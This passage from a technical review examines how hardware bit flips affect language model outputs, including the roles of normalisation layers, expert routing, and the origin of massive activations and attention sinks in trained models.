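| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple choice with reasoning) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% (4.6 to 7.6%) |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% (40 to 76%) |

Flipping the sign bit gave nearly the same results. Among 10,000 requests like those in MMLU-Pro that the model would otherwise answer correctly, reading the corrupted copy would change about 6,400 responses and make about 380 of them wrong. For TriviaQA, it would change only about 53, but 31 of those would be wrong. Reasoning and programs can be written correctly in many ways, but changing a short answer often changes the fact it states. The 59% of changed TriviaQA answers scored as wrong is somewhat too high, because the automatic scoring rejected some correct answers with unusual spelling or wording. When Yamamoto and Matsuura read the answers themselves, the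 share was 47%.

Many changed responses are no worse than normal variation. Grouping requests differently on the server, which slightly alters the rounding, changed 11% of the MBPP+ answers but made none wrong. It made 1.5% of the MMLU-Pro answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flip. Studies that count every changed token as corruption therefore greatly overstate the harm on some tasks.

Almost all the harm occurred on questions that the model did not always answer correctly even without a fault. With no fault present, Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers to each question and called a question fragile if at least one answer was wrong. Fragile questions made up 11% of the TriviaQA set and accounted for all 204 harmful changes. On MMLU-Pro, they made up half the set and accounted for 627 of 659 harmful changes. A fault's effect thus depends on which questions users ask as well as on the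 fault itself.

They also tested whether the model still obeyed an instruction to refuse medical questions. With 11 of the 30 flips, the model refused but then made a medical claim, though on only two of the requests.

These results come from one model, one shared opening and two bit positions that rarely cause a collapse. Flipping the top exponent bit made the responses incoherent at two of the three positions tested.

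### What the damaged text looks like

A fault may produce obviously damaged text, such as the repeated or meaningless tokens that Sun and colleagues found, or fluent text that contains an error. In one fluent solution, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus in the second step, and the model carried the mistake through to its final answer.

For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, almost all the harm from memory faults may come from distorted text. Sun and colleagues report distorted text in 13.28% of outputs under memory faults, compared with 0.89% to 1.21% under computation faults. If distortion affects correct and incorrect answers equally often, it alone would lower the score by 13.28%, close to Qwen's measured loss of 13.09%. Falcon3-7B produced fewer distorted answers but still lost 9.36%, so more of its loss must come from wrong answers in fluent text.

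Wen and colleagues use four categories of faulty output. Token corruption is nonsense or malformed tokens. Language drift is grammatical text that switches languages. Huang and colleagues also saw this when DeepSeek moved from English to Chinese. Logical corruption is fluent text with contradictions, wrong derivations or loops. Premature termination is an answer that stops before the reasoning is finished.

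Wen and colleagues flipped weight bits at increasing rates in three models solving competition mathematics problems. At the lowest rates, nearly all the wrong answers showed logical corruption. Language drift and premature termination appeared at intermediate rates, and token corruption dominated at high rates. The researchers describe this as staged degradation, from faulty reasoning to total collapse.

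The first stage is doubtful. At the lowest bit-flip rate, $10^{-12}$, a model with eight billion 16-bit weights receives 0.13 flipped bits on average, so about 88% of the runs contain no fault at all. The models also fail some competition problems on fault-free hardware, and those failures would look like logical corruption too. The later stages are more convincing. At $10^{-9}$, the same model receives about 128 flips, of which about eight hit a top exponent bit, so a collapse is unsurprising.

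In programming tasks, wrong answers switched abruptly from mostly logical corruption at rates up to $10^{-9}$ to only token corruption at higher rates. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the strict rules of code, but they used different models for code and mathematics, so the models may be responsible. Strict syntax could explain why more programs fail, but not why the model writes nonsense.

The location of the flips also affected the type of failure. Flips in the attention and feed-forward weights caused token corruption at flip rates between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-8}$. Flips in the embedding table, which holds the starting vector for each token, mostly caused logical corruption or language drift even at $10^{-7}$. The model reads only one row of that table for each token, so most of the flipped bits there do not affect a given answer.

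### Tasks, reasoning steps and beam search

Sun and colleagues found that the average loss was roughly twice as large on generative tasks as on multiple-choice ones. In their multiple-choice tests, the model scores each option instead of writing text, so an error affects the answer only if it changes which option scores highest. In generated text, a wrong token can cause errors in all the tokens that follow.

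A longer answer can also give a model a chance to recover. With computation faults at the first token, the models Huang and colleagues tested lost 5.1% of their score on BoolQ but only 2.0% on GSM8K, where the first token of a written-out solution is rarely the answer. The same models lost 9.3% on HumanEval, so the loss varies greatly among generative tasks.

Sun and colleagues tested this recovery on GSM8K with and without chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. When they injected computation faults only into the steps, both models kept almost exactly their fault-free score. With memory faults, the models kept about 90% of their score with chain of thought and less without it. The computation-fault test favours chain of thought because the faults never occur while the model is writing its final answer, as they do when it answers directly. The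 memory-fault test is fairer because the wrong weight is present throughout in both cases.

Sun and colleagues found that GSM8K was their most vulnerable dataset, with an average loss of 3.85%. Nearly all of that average comes from losses of 13.09% and 9.36% under memory faults, which largely explains the apparent contradiction with the results above. If the average gives equal weight to two models and three fault types, computation faults caused an average loss of only about 0.2%. Written reasoning therefore seems robust to a temporary error but not to a weight that is wrong at every step.

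Beam search can also help a model recover from a fault. Unlike greedy decoding, it keeps several partial texts and ranks them by the combined probability of their tokens. If a fault puts a bad token into one text, later tokens may fit it poorly, which lowers its ranking. Sun and colleagues tested six beams on translation and summarisation, flipping two bits in an activation. Beam search clearly helped two models trained specially for those tasks, but the improvement for the general-purpose models was not statistically significant. Two beams gave about as much protection as six and took less time. Sun and colleagues did not test beam search against memory faults, which would affect every beam.

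### Does routing between experts limit the damage?

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with several alternatives, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. A wrong weight in one expert directly affects only the tokens sent to that expert, so one might expect these models to tolerate memory faults well.

Two studies only partly agree on whether mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable to faults than ordinary models. Sun and colleagues compared a Llama-based model that uses two of eight experts per token with an ordinary Llama model of three billion parameters. The expert model was slightly more vulnerable on multiple-choice questions but less vulnerable in translation and question answering. Huang and colleagues compared Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE with Phi-3.5-mini, using only multiple-choice questions. The expert model was about as sensitive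 to computation faults and more robust to memory faults. With a wrong weight during prefill, Phi-3.5-MoE lost 0.66 points on ARC and 1.50 on BoolQ, while Phi-3.5-mini lost 1.38 and 2.33.

Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a fault in an unused expert has no effect. This protects the model well during decoding, when it processes one token at a time and, if it uses two of eight experts, has a 75% chance of avoiding the faulty one. The protection is weaker during prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt. If each token independently had a 75% chance, the probability that all 30 tokens in a prompt avoided the faulty expert would be about 0.02%. Some tokens would almost certainly be corrupted, and attention could then spread the error to other tokens and change which experts they use in later blocks. Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker multiple-choice results to this, since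 those answers depend on a single pass over the prompt.

This account doesn't explain why Phi's expert model did better on the same kind of task. Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in a weight, while Huang and colleagues flipped one. Microsoft trained one of the expert models, and an individual developer published the other on Hugging Face. Both studies found small differences, and neither compared an expert model with an ordinary one matched in size and training.

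Both groups consider the router a weak point. When Sun and colleagues corrupted only router weights during translation, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of the runs. In 47.4% of those runs, at least one output token changed, so about 37% of all the router faults altered the text. Yet the two translation scores fell by only 2.1% and 1.8%. Huang and colleagues call the effect of router faults severe, but they note that routers hold less than 0.1% of the parameters, so a random memory fault will rarely hit one.

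## Do normalisation layers contain errors or make them worse?

Sun and colleagues conclude that normalisation layers contain errors before the errors spread widely. In the trace they published, a fault in block 10 produced a row of enormous values, and the next normalisation brought them back to ordinary size. Xie and colleagues, who flipped bits in the integer results of matrix multiplications, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They found that errors in the attention output projection and the last feed-forward matrix did far more harm than errors elsewhere, and they attribute this to the normalisation that follows these two components. The pattern appeared in both OPT-1.3B, which uses LayerNorm, and LLaMA-2-7B, which uses RMSNorm.

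### What normalisation restores and what it loses

Sun and colleagues call the fault in this trace masked, but here "masked" means only that the very large values have disappeared. The map behind the trace shows 50 rows and 50 columns of each tensor, coloured by magnitude on a logarithmic scale. In a model of width 4,096, 50 values are about 1% of each token's vector.

A map like this would look normal even if the token's content were gone. In the earlier example, a flip in the up-projection shifted every entry by about 66. The next RMSNorm brings the entries back to around 1, but the vector's cosine similarity to the correct one is only about 0.015. An overflow that makes RMSNorm output zeros would also remove the large values from the map.

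Normalisation can leave the other tokens almost unaffected, even though the corrupted token loses nearly all its content. Suppose a later token gives the corrupted one an attention weight of 2%, and the value matrix leaves vectors at roughly their original size. Without normalisation, the error would add about 1.3 to each entry of the later token's attention-weighted average, which is more than the ordinary entries of about 1. With normalisation, it adds about 0.02.

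This explains much of the disagreement, because the two studies corrupted different numbers of tokens. Sun and colleagues corrupted one number, and most single tokens in a prompt have little effect on the answer. Xie and colleagues injected errors at a given rate. For a 1,000-token prompt, the attention output projection in one block of LLaMA-2-7B produces 4.1 million results of 32 bits each. A bit error rate of one in a million would flip about 131 bits in that block, or about 4,200 across all 32 blocks. Most would be low-order bits that hardly matter, but the rest could ruin many tokens in the same prompt.

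The explanation is still based on arithmetic. A direct test would compare the directions of the corrupted and clean vectors after each normalisation.

### One large error or many small ones

Errors with the same total size can do very different amounts of damage, and the formulas show why. Xie and colleagues examined the trade-off between the size and frequency of errors in both sensitive and resilient components.

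Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each with 4,096 entries of size 1, and add errors that total 64,000 just before an RMSNorm:

| How the total is divided | Tokens affected | Size the ordinary entries keep |
|---|---|---|
| One error of 64,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 errors of 640, each in a different token | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 errors of 64, one in each token | 1,000 | 71% |
| 64,000 errors of 1, 64 in each token | 1,000 | 99% |

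Many tiny errors are almost harmless. A single huge error destroys one token, which is serious only if the answer depends on that token. Errors that nearly wipe out a tenth of the prompt may well be the worst case. Once an error is much longer than the token's own vector, making it larger adds little damage, so the same total error would do more harm if spread over several tokens.

Errors in the key projection, one of the resilient components, have a different limit. Converting its results back to 8-bit integers reduces an error of a million integer steps to at most a few hundred. Ten thousand errors of 100 steps have the same total, but most of them would pass through at full size. A single large error in the key projection should therefore be much less dangerous than many moderate ones.

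Both limits cap the size of an error, but only normalisation makes the neighbouring numbers pay for it. The 8-bit limit applies to each number separately, so clipping one leaves the others unchanged, while RMSNorm divides the whole vector by the same number. (A quantisation scheme that sets its scale from the largest value it encounters would behave more like RMSNorm, because one huge value would push the others towards zero.)

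### Is narrowing the vector to blame?

Huang and colleagues also found the down-projection to be the weakest component, but they explain it differently. They injected computation faults into each part of the last block during the first-token pass and measured accuracy on BoolQ. The gate- and up-projections were the most resilient, while the query, key and value projections and the normalisation layers fell in between. The down-projection was the most vulnerable in all three models:

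| | Phi | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without faults | 84.00% | 82.13% | 85.01% |
| Accuracy with faults in the down-projection | 76.78% | 72.13% | 74.58% |
| Loss in percentage points | 7.2 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Width before and after the down-projection | 8,192 to 3,072 | 11,008 to 4,096 | 24,576 to 3,072 |

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the change in width. In their account, a layer that widens the vector spreads an error over more numbers and averages it out, while a layer that narrows it concentrates the accumulated error.

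The order of operations is evidence against this explanation. LLMFI corrupts a layer's finished output, so a fault in the gate- or up-projection occurs after the vector has been widened, and the error then passes through the down-projection, which narrows the vector. A fault in the down-projection's output occurs after the narrowing. If narrowing amplified errors, the gate- and up-projections should be the vulnerable layers.

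The sizes of the losses don't fit an effect of width well either. Gemma's down-projection narrows the vector eightfold and DeepSeek's only 2.7-fold, yet their losses are nearly equal. Phi has the same ratio as DeepSeek but loses almost three points less. A comparison of three models that differ in many other ways can't rule out an effect of width, but these figures don't support one.

Xie and colleagues found that the attention output projection was one of the two sensitive components in LLaMA-2-7B. Narrowing can't explain this result either, because the projection maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 numbers.

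### Writing to the residual stream

The model adds the results of both the attention output and the down-projection directly to the residual stream. *BitFlipScope* calls these additions the dominant pathway by which information moves through the model's depth, and finds corrupted blocks by scaling a block's contribution up or down. If the block contains a corrupted weight, scaling up strengthens the fault's effect and scaling down weakens it.

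| Component | Narrows the vector? | Writes directly to the stream? | Xie and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | No | No | Less sensitive | Intermediate |
| Attention output projection | No | Yes | Highly sensitive | Less sensitive than the down-projection |
| Gate- and up-projections | No | No | Less sensitive | Most resilient |
| Down-projection | Yes | Yes | Highly sensitive | Most sensitive |

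An error in the output of a component that writes to the residual stream enters the stream at full size. Suppose a float16 bit flip turns 0.02 into 1,311 in the down-projection's output. If the stream's other entries are around 1, the next RMSNorm shrinks them to about 5% of their normal size. The same error in the up-projection's output is first multiplied by a gate value, say 0.1, and then by down-projection weights of around 0.02. It changes each entry of the stream by about 2.6, and the next RMSNorm shrinks the token's original content to about 36% of its normal size.

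Errors in the gate are often smaller still, because SiLU, the gate function in most of these models, turns large negative numbers into almost zero. If a flip changes a gate entry from −0.5 to −32,768, the output changes only from −0.19 to about 0. SiLU does not shrink large positive numbers in this way.

Huang and colleagues provide further evidence that the harm is concentrated in the components that write to the residual stream. When they protected only the attention output projection and the down-projection from computation errors, they prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss on four tasks, even though these two projections perform only about 31% of the matrix-multiplication work. The result does not show how much of the harm came from each projection.

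Huang and colleagues found the down-projection more vulnerable than the attention output, although both write to the residual stream and the last block's attention output also feeds the feed-forward layer after it. Writing to the stream therefore doesn't fully explain a component's vulnerability. The difference may arise because the two components typically produce numbers of different sizes, so the same bit flip causes errors of different sizes.

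The number format is another possible cause in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The attention output feeds directly into the stream, but it also stays in floating point, so its errors can be larger. Different formats can't explain Huang and colleagues' ranking, because they ran all the components in float16. Xia and colleagues saw large changes in the stream after errors in the values, which also suggests that the format matters, because attention in 8-bit integers would limit such errors before they reached the output projection.

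### Does it matter that normalisation comes next?

Xie and colleagues' explanation needs a small correction. *LAMP* (2026), a study of mixed-precision inference, points out that neither pre-norm nor post-norm models apply normalisation immediately after a matrix product, since the addition to the residual stream comes first. Errors in a query or a gate value also reach a normalisation eventually, but softmax or the gate function can limit them first. The attention output and the down-projection differ only in that nothing limits their errors before normalisation.

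The two explanations therefore describe two steps in the same process. A large error enters the stream at full size, and the next normalisation then shrinks everything else in the vector. Models that also normalise each layer's output before adding it to the stream make it possible to separate these steps, because a normalisation comes immediately after the attention output and down-projection matrices. If that position makes a component fragile, these matrices should be even more sensitive in such models, but the extra normalisation should make them less sensitive if the problem is errors entering the stream at full size.

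The only direct evidence favours the second prediction. *FATCAT* (2026), a security study, found that overflowing values damaged Llama models as a whole, whereas the extra output normalisation in Gemma models set the affected layer's contribution to zero and left the rest working. This agrees with the overflow arithmetic, but the comparison is not controlled, because the two families also differ in training and other design choices. It also covers only overflow, not smaller spikes.

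The 10.4-point loss that Huang and colleagues found in Gemma doesn't contradict this, because it doesn't measure the effect of output normalisation. They tested the first-generation Gemma 7B and describe its blocks as nearly identical in structure to Phi's, with one normalisation before attention and one before the feed-forward layer.

### Faults inside the normalisation itself

Errors can also arise inside a normalisation layer. Chai and colleagues ran 5,000 fault injections per model and compared each component's output with that of a fault-free run. For each component, they calculated how often a changed output led to a wrong model output. LayerNorm was among the more robust components, while the final matrix that produces the logits was among the more vulnerable.

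This measures how well the model tolerates errors in a normalisation layer's output, not how well normalisation handles errors from elsewhere. In a pre-norm model, a wrong number in that output goes to the next projection, while the residual stream keeps a clean copy of the token's vector. A wrong logit can change the next token immediately, because no later layer can reduce the error.

The exception is an error in the divisor, which rescales every entry of the token's vector. If it makes the result 100 times too large, the attention scores can grow by a factor of 10,000, because the query and the key both grow by a factor of 100. But each normalisation computes only one divisor per token and thousands of output values, so a fault in a randomly chosen value will rarely affect the divisor. A permanent defect in the circuit that computes square roots could corrupt it repeatedly.

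### LayerNorm or RMSNorm?

No published experiment appears to have injected the same faults into two language models that differ only in whether they use LayerNorm or RMSNorm. There also appear to be no such comparisons of pre-norm with post-norm, or of models with and without normalisation.

Xie and colleagues tested one model with each kind of normalisation, but OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B differ in more than normalisation. LLaMA is about five times as large and has three feed-forward matrices and uses SiLU, while OPT has two and uses ReLU, which sets every negative number to zero. The researchers also scored the two models on different measures. Even so, the comparison suggests that the weakness of the attention output and the last feed-forward matrix is not specific to either kind of normalisation.

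We can't use the two large campaigns to compare LayerNorm with RMSNorm, because all their main models use RMSNorm. Chai and colleagues tested GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, and Llama 3.2, which uses RMSNorm, but these models also differ in size, training and architecture, so we can't attribute differences in their results to normalisation alone. Their general finding about "LayerNorm" covers both types of normalisation.

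A controlled test should be possible with existing models. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, show how to convert a trained LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model that gives the same outputs. The method makes the mean zero beforehand, so that LayerNorm has nothing left to subtract. If $W$ is the matrix before the normalisation and has $m$ rows, the converted matrix is

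$$V=\left(I-\frac{1}{m}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)W$$

This subtracts from each column of $W$ its own average. The entries of $Vx$ then add up to zero for any input $x$, and

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Vx)=\mathrm{LayerNorm}(Wx)$$

The conversion has to treat everything that adds to a transformer's residual stream in this way, because a sum of zero-mean vectors also has zero mean. Guo and colleagues developed the method to speed up inference, and found that it works for all the LayerNorms in GPT-2, BLOOM, OPT and Phi, an earlier member of the family that Huang and colleagues tested. OPT-1.3B, which Xie and colleagues studied, could therefore be tested before and after conversion, serving as its own control.

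The equation holds for any input, including a corrupted one, so both versions should produce the same result after an error in a query, a key or the first feed-forward matrix, apart from rounding and overflow. They can differ only after faults in the converted matrices, their results or the stream itself. In practice, these are mainly faults in the attention output and the last feed-forward matrix, the two components that Xie and colleagues found most sensitive.

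Even there, the difference should usually be small. After a single large spike, LayerNorm's output differs from RMSNorm's only by a slight offset, and both lose the token's content because they divide it by a large number.

### When subtracting the mean could help

LayerNorm should have an advantage when an error shifts all the entries of a vector by the same amount. Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026), in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, describe such a case. If every weight in a matrix changes from $w$ to $aw+b$, with $a$ positive, output $i$ changes as follows:

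$$y_i\;\to\;a\,y_i+b\sum_j x_j$$

RMSNorm can absorb the factor $a$ because it rescales the vector, but it doesn't remove the offset, which is the same for every output. Aizpurua and colleagues argue that early layers are especially sensitive to this offset because the residual stream only partly dilutes it.

A hardware fault could cause a shift like this if it corrupted a number shared by a whole matrix. Some quantised models store a "zero point", a constant subtracted from the integer weights before scaling, and an error in it shifts all the weights that share it. Most schemes use separate zero points for small groups or single channels, so a uniform shift across the whole output is unlikely.

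Data from Aizpurua and colleagues suggest that an RMSNorm model can tolerate a substantial shift in some locations. After reducing the weights of Llama 3.1-8B to a small set of shared values, they shifted all the values in one gate projection in the middle of the network by about half the weights' standard deviation. Perplexity rose only from 9.08 to 9.13. However, the gate projection doesn't write directly to the residual stream, so this is a mild test of how RMSNorm handles an offset. They also changed the weights deliberately rather than injecting bit flips.

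Centring, the subtraction of the mean, also affects networks without faults. Guo and colleagues trained simple feed-forward networks on two small image-recognition datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The length of the vector entering the last layer stayed within a narrower range with LayerNorm, which centres, than with RMSNorm, which doesn't. A steadier length isn't always an advantage when faults occur, because a spike must be larger to dominate the divisor when the vector is longer. A network whose vectors sometimes grow long might therefore be more robust at those moments.

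In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-nano, a model with 124 million parameters, and measured the range of the activations entering each down-projection. Healthy models produced spikes in the early layers. Across 22 runs, the spikes were smaller when normalisation subtracted the mean or a chosen percentile. The runs also differed in their activation function and in how they set activations to zero, so they were not matched pairs.

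Smaller spikes could make a wrong weight less harmful, because the activation multiplies the weight's error. With the common GELU activation function, the range in the second layer was about 43. With a squared version of ReLU, it reached 1,055 in the worst run. A weight error of 0.5 could therefore shift an output by about 21 in the first model and by more than 500 in the second. If centring also reduces spikes in models with billions of parameters, it could indirectly limit the harm from memory faults. Shvetsov and colleagues did not test larger language models or inject faults.

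## Why do healthy models contain a few enormous activations?

Most trained language models produce a handful of activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest, usually in the same few places. The leading explanation is that these activations give attention layers a fixed token to attend to when nothing else in the text is relevant. Models trained without them perform about as well, so they seem to be a by-product of the usual architecture and training method rather than a requirement of language modelling.

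### Size and position

Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median at the same layer. Three of the models they examined give an idea of the scale:

| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | The first token, and the first full stop or newline |
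| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | The first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

For a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B produces about 40,000 activations in the residual stream at one layer, and at most four of them are massive. Their values barely depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

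In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, the massive activations appear in the output of layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30, and then shrink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced each change to a single feed-forward layer. The one in layer 2 adds the huge values to the residual stream, and the one in layer 31 cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The layers in between change these coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. No layer has learned to cancel a spike caused by a hardware fault.

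### Setting them to zero or to their mean

To test whether the model needs these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear and ran the rest of the computation as usual. When they set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, slightly below the 40% that random guessing would give. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

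When Sun, Chen and colleagues instead set the massive activations to their average values, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore needs these large values, but they carry almost no information about the text. The researchers compare them to bias terms, the constants that some layers add to their output.

A bit flip could have a similar effect, since flipping the top exponent bit of a massive activation reduces it to nearly zero. But only four of the roughly four million activations at each layer of the residual stream are massive for a 1,000-token prompt, so random fault injection would almost never hit one. A single flip would also remove only one of the four.

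Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on 18 models. They put the usual beginning-of-sequence marker in front of each text, which the original experiments left out by default. Replacing the massive activations with their means again changed almost nothing. The effect of setting them to zero varied enormously:

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Perplexity after zeroing |
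|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | $2.8\times10^{24}$ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

When their massive activations are zeroed, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B have perplexities far above 32,000, the perplexity of guessing evenly among 32,000 possible tokens. This means they become confident in wrong tokens. But zeroing massive activations changed perplexity by at most 0.5% in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. OLMo-2 had no massive activations.

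Owen and colleagues conclude that massive activations are not always important, and they found no reliable way to predict when they are. They noticed that zeroing these activations tends to be most harmful in models where they appear abruptly. The method may partly explain this, because zeroing an activation once, where it first appears, removes it only if later layers don't add to it. In Falcon-2-11B the largest values grow in several steps, so later layers may rebuild what the experiment removed. A fairer test would zero the same coordinates after every layer.

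Some other early findings did not generalise either. In several Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, the massive activations keep growing with depth instead of staying constant. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models, they also occur on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". Gemma-7B has them only if the text starts with the beginning-of-sequence marker. But in every model that had them, massive activations were few and lay in very few coordinates.

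### How a feed-forward layer creates the spike

Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the sudden jump to how a feed-forward layer multiplies its gate-projection by its up-projection. For the tokens that develop spikes, they found that SiLU, the gate function, passes its input through almost unchanged. Both factors then grow in proportion to the layer's input, so the layer's output grows with the square of that input.

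For an ordinary coordinate, many such products partly cancel. For the spike coordinates, one input direction dominates. If $s$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, $\lambda$ is the strength of the amplification and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and the normalised input $x$, the output in coordinate $k$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)_k\approx\lambda\,(s^\top x)^2=\lambda\,d\cos^2\theta$$

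because a normalised vector of width $d$ has length $\sqrt d$. (The paper's own last step gives $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which leaves out the square.) Take a width of 4,096 and a $\lambda$ of 2. An input unrelated to $s$ typically has a cosine of about 1/64, which gives an output of 2. An input with a cosine of 0.6 gives about 2,900.

The first token almost always points in the direction $s$, whatever word it is. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention weight on itself is always 1 and the attention layer just multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which turns it towards $s$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every vocabulary item in first position in each of seven models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed a spike. The exceptions were mostly characters that hardly appeared in the training data. Full stops and newlines can also develop spikes because many attention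 heads in the early layers make them attend mainly to themselves, much as the first token does.

It is less clear whether all the spike coordinates respond to the same direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found nearly identical directions in LLaMA2-7B, which would explain why the spikes rise together and keep almost fixed proportions. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, found little sign of this in a Llama model with 1.28 billion parameters. The directions for its massive coordinates had a typical cosine similarity of 0.53, compared with 0.46 for ordinary coordinates. But they count a coordinate as massive if it ever exceeds five times the median, not 1,000 times, so some of their ten coordinates may not meet the stricter definition. Both groups did find unusually strong amplification in the massive coordinates.

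### Is one layer responsible?

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the spike to two parts of the layer where it first appears, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. The RMSNorm before the feed-forward network enlarges the first token's vector more than the others, because much of that vector lies in coordinates with large learned gains. The feed-forward network then amplifies it far more.

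Shi and colleagues tested this by removing each part in turn. Without the feed-forward layer, a spike still emerged in the middle of the network but faded in deeper layers. Without the RMSNorm, the spike lasted through the network but was much smaller. This fits the squared formula, in which halving the input cuts the output to a quarter. The researchers conclude that the feed-forward layer creates and sustains the spike, while the RMSNorm controls its size.

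The first result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a single layer explains everything, since other layers evidently produced a spike without that layer. The residual stream carries any value forward unless something cancels it, so the fading must come from later layers adding values of the opposite sign. Removing part of a trained model shows what that model depends on, but not what it would have learned without that part.

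Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested that second question by training models with seven billion parameters from scratch. The largest activation in the standard version was 3,818. It was 688 in a version with a linear feed-forward layer and 637 in one built only from attention layers, and in both versions the large activations grew gradually over many layers. Large activations therefore do not require a standard feed-forward layer, but such a layer makes them much larger and can do so in one step.

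That step seems to occur at a consistent layer in each model. Shi and colleagues place it at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues independently found the same layers for the two Qwen models, along with a further increase in layer 5 of Qwen2.5-7B.

### Why later layers leave it alone

Most later layers leave the spike in place, although any of them could in principle subtract it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute this to what they call read-blindness. In four models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, the matrices that read the residual stream had unusually small weights for the massive coordinates, while the matrices that write to it did not. Layers therefore respond weakly to the spike but can keep adding to it.

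"Blindness" overstates the effect, however. Their score for coordinate $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+r_k}$$

where $r_k$ is the sum of the squared weights that read coordinate $k$, divided by the average of that sum over all coordinates. A score of 0.5 is average and a score of 1 means that the matrix ignores the coordinate completely. In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, the typical massive coordinate scored 0.75 for the value projection and 0.63 for the feed-forward layer. The corresponding columns of weights are about 58% and 77% as long as average. These are also each coordinate's highest scores in any layer, so most layers read it more strongly. Since a normalised spike can be dozens of times larger than the entries around it, the layer still receives a strong signal from it.

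Normalisation is another reason later layers don't correct the spike. It gives a dominant spike almost the same value whatever its original size, so a later layer can detect the spike but can barely distinguish 2,000 from 3,000.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also trained models in which some matrices could not become read-blind. When they forced the value projection to read all directions equally, the largest activation fell only from 2,270 to about 2,100, and the other matrices remained read-blind. When they fixed the feed-forward layer's input matrices at random values, the largest activation fell to 681. They interpret these results as the remaining matrices compensating for the constrained ones. The results could equally mean that the spike does not depend on read-blindness. Settling the question would require a model in which none of the matrices can become read-blind.

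In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, read-blindness in the feed-forward layers was clearly visible after 2,300 training steps, while strong amplification took 4,500. This order suggests a causal link but, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't prove one.

### From spike to attention sink

Normalisation turns every token that has the model's own spike into nearly the same vector, so its key is nearly the same in every text. In many attention heads, the queries of other tokens point towards this key, which gives the spike token a high score. If its score is 10 higher than those of 999 other tokens, softmax gives it 96% of the attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

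The sink token's value vector is also nearly constant, so a head that attends mostly to the sink adds roughly the same vector to every later token. Sun, Chen and colleagues saw this in LLaMA2-7B, where the contributions from the first token and the first full stop were almost identical across the sentence.

An attention head always outputs an average of values, even when no earlier token is useful. Attending to the sink lets the head do very little, because it replaces that average with a harmless constant. The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it.

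The best evidence for this account comes from models with another way to reduce a head's output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues added a gate that scales each head's output based on the current token's vector. The sink ratio, roughly the share of heads that concentrate on the first token, fell from 46.0% to 6.4%. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 186, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. A gate with a fixed setting for each head had much less effect, leaving a sink ratio of 41.3% and a largest activation of 1,884. So the first gate removes most of the sinks because it can turn a head down for one token and up for another.

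Another experiment by Shi and colleagues shows how much a model can depend on the sink token. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, they hid half of the first token's coordinates from the attention layers that follow the spike. Hiding the half with the largest activations reduced accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of practical reasoning, from 80% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. Hiding the half with the largest RMSNorm gains left accuracy at 81%. The second method probably leaves the spike untouched, since accuracy should otherwise have collapsed there too, although Shi and colleagues describe it as suppressing the dominant coordinates.

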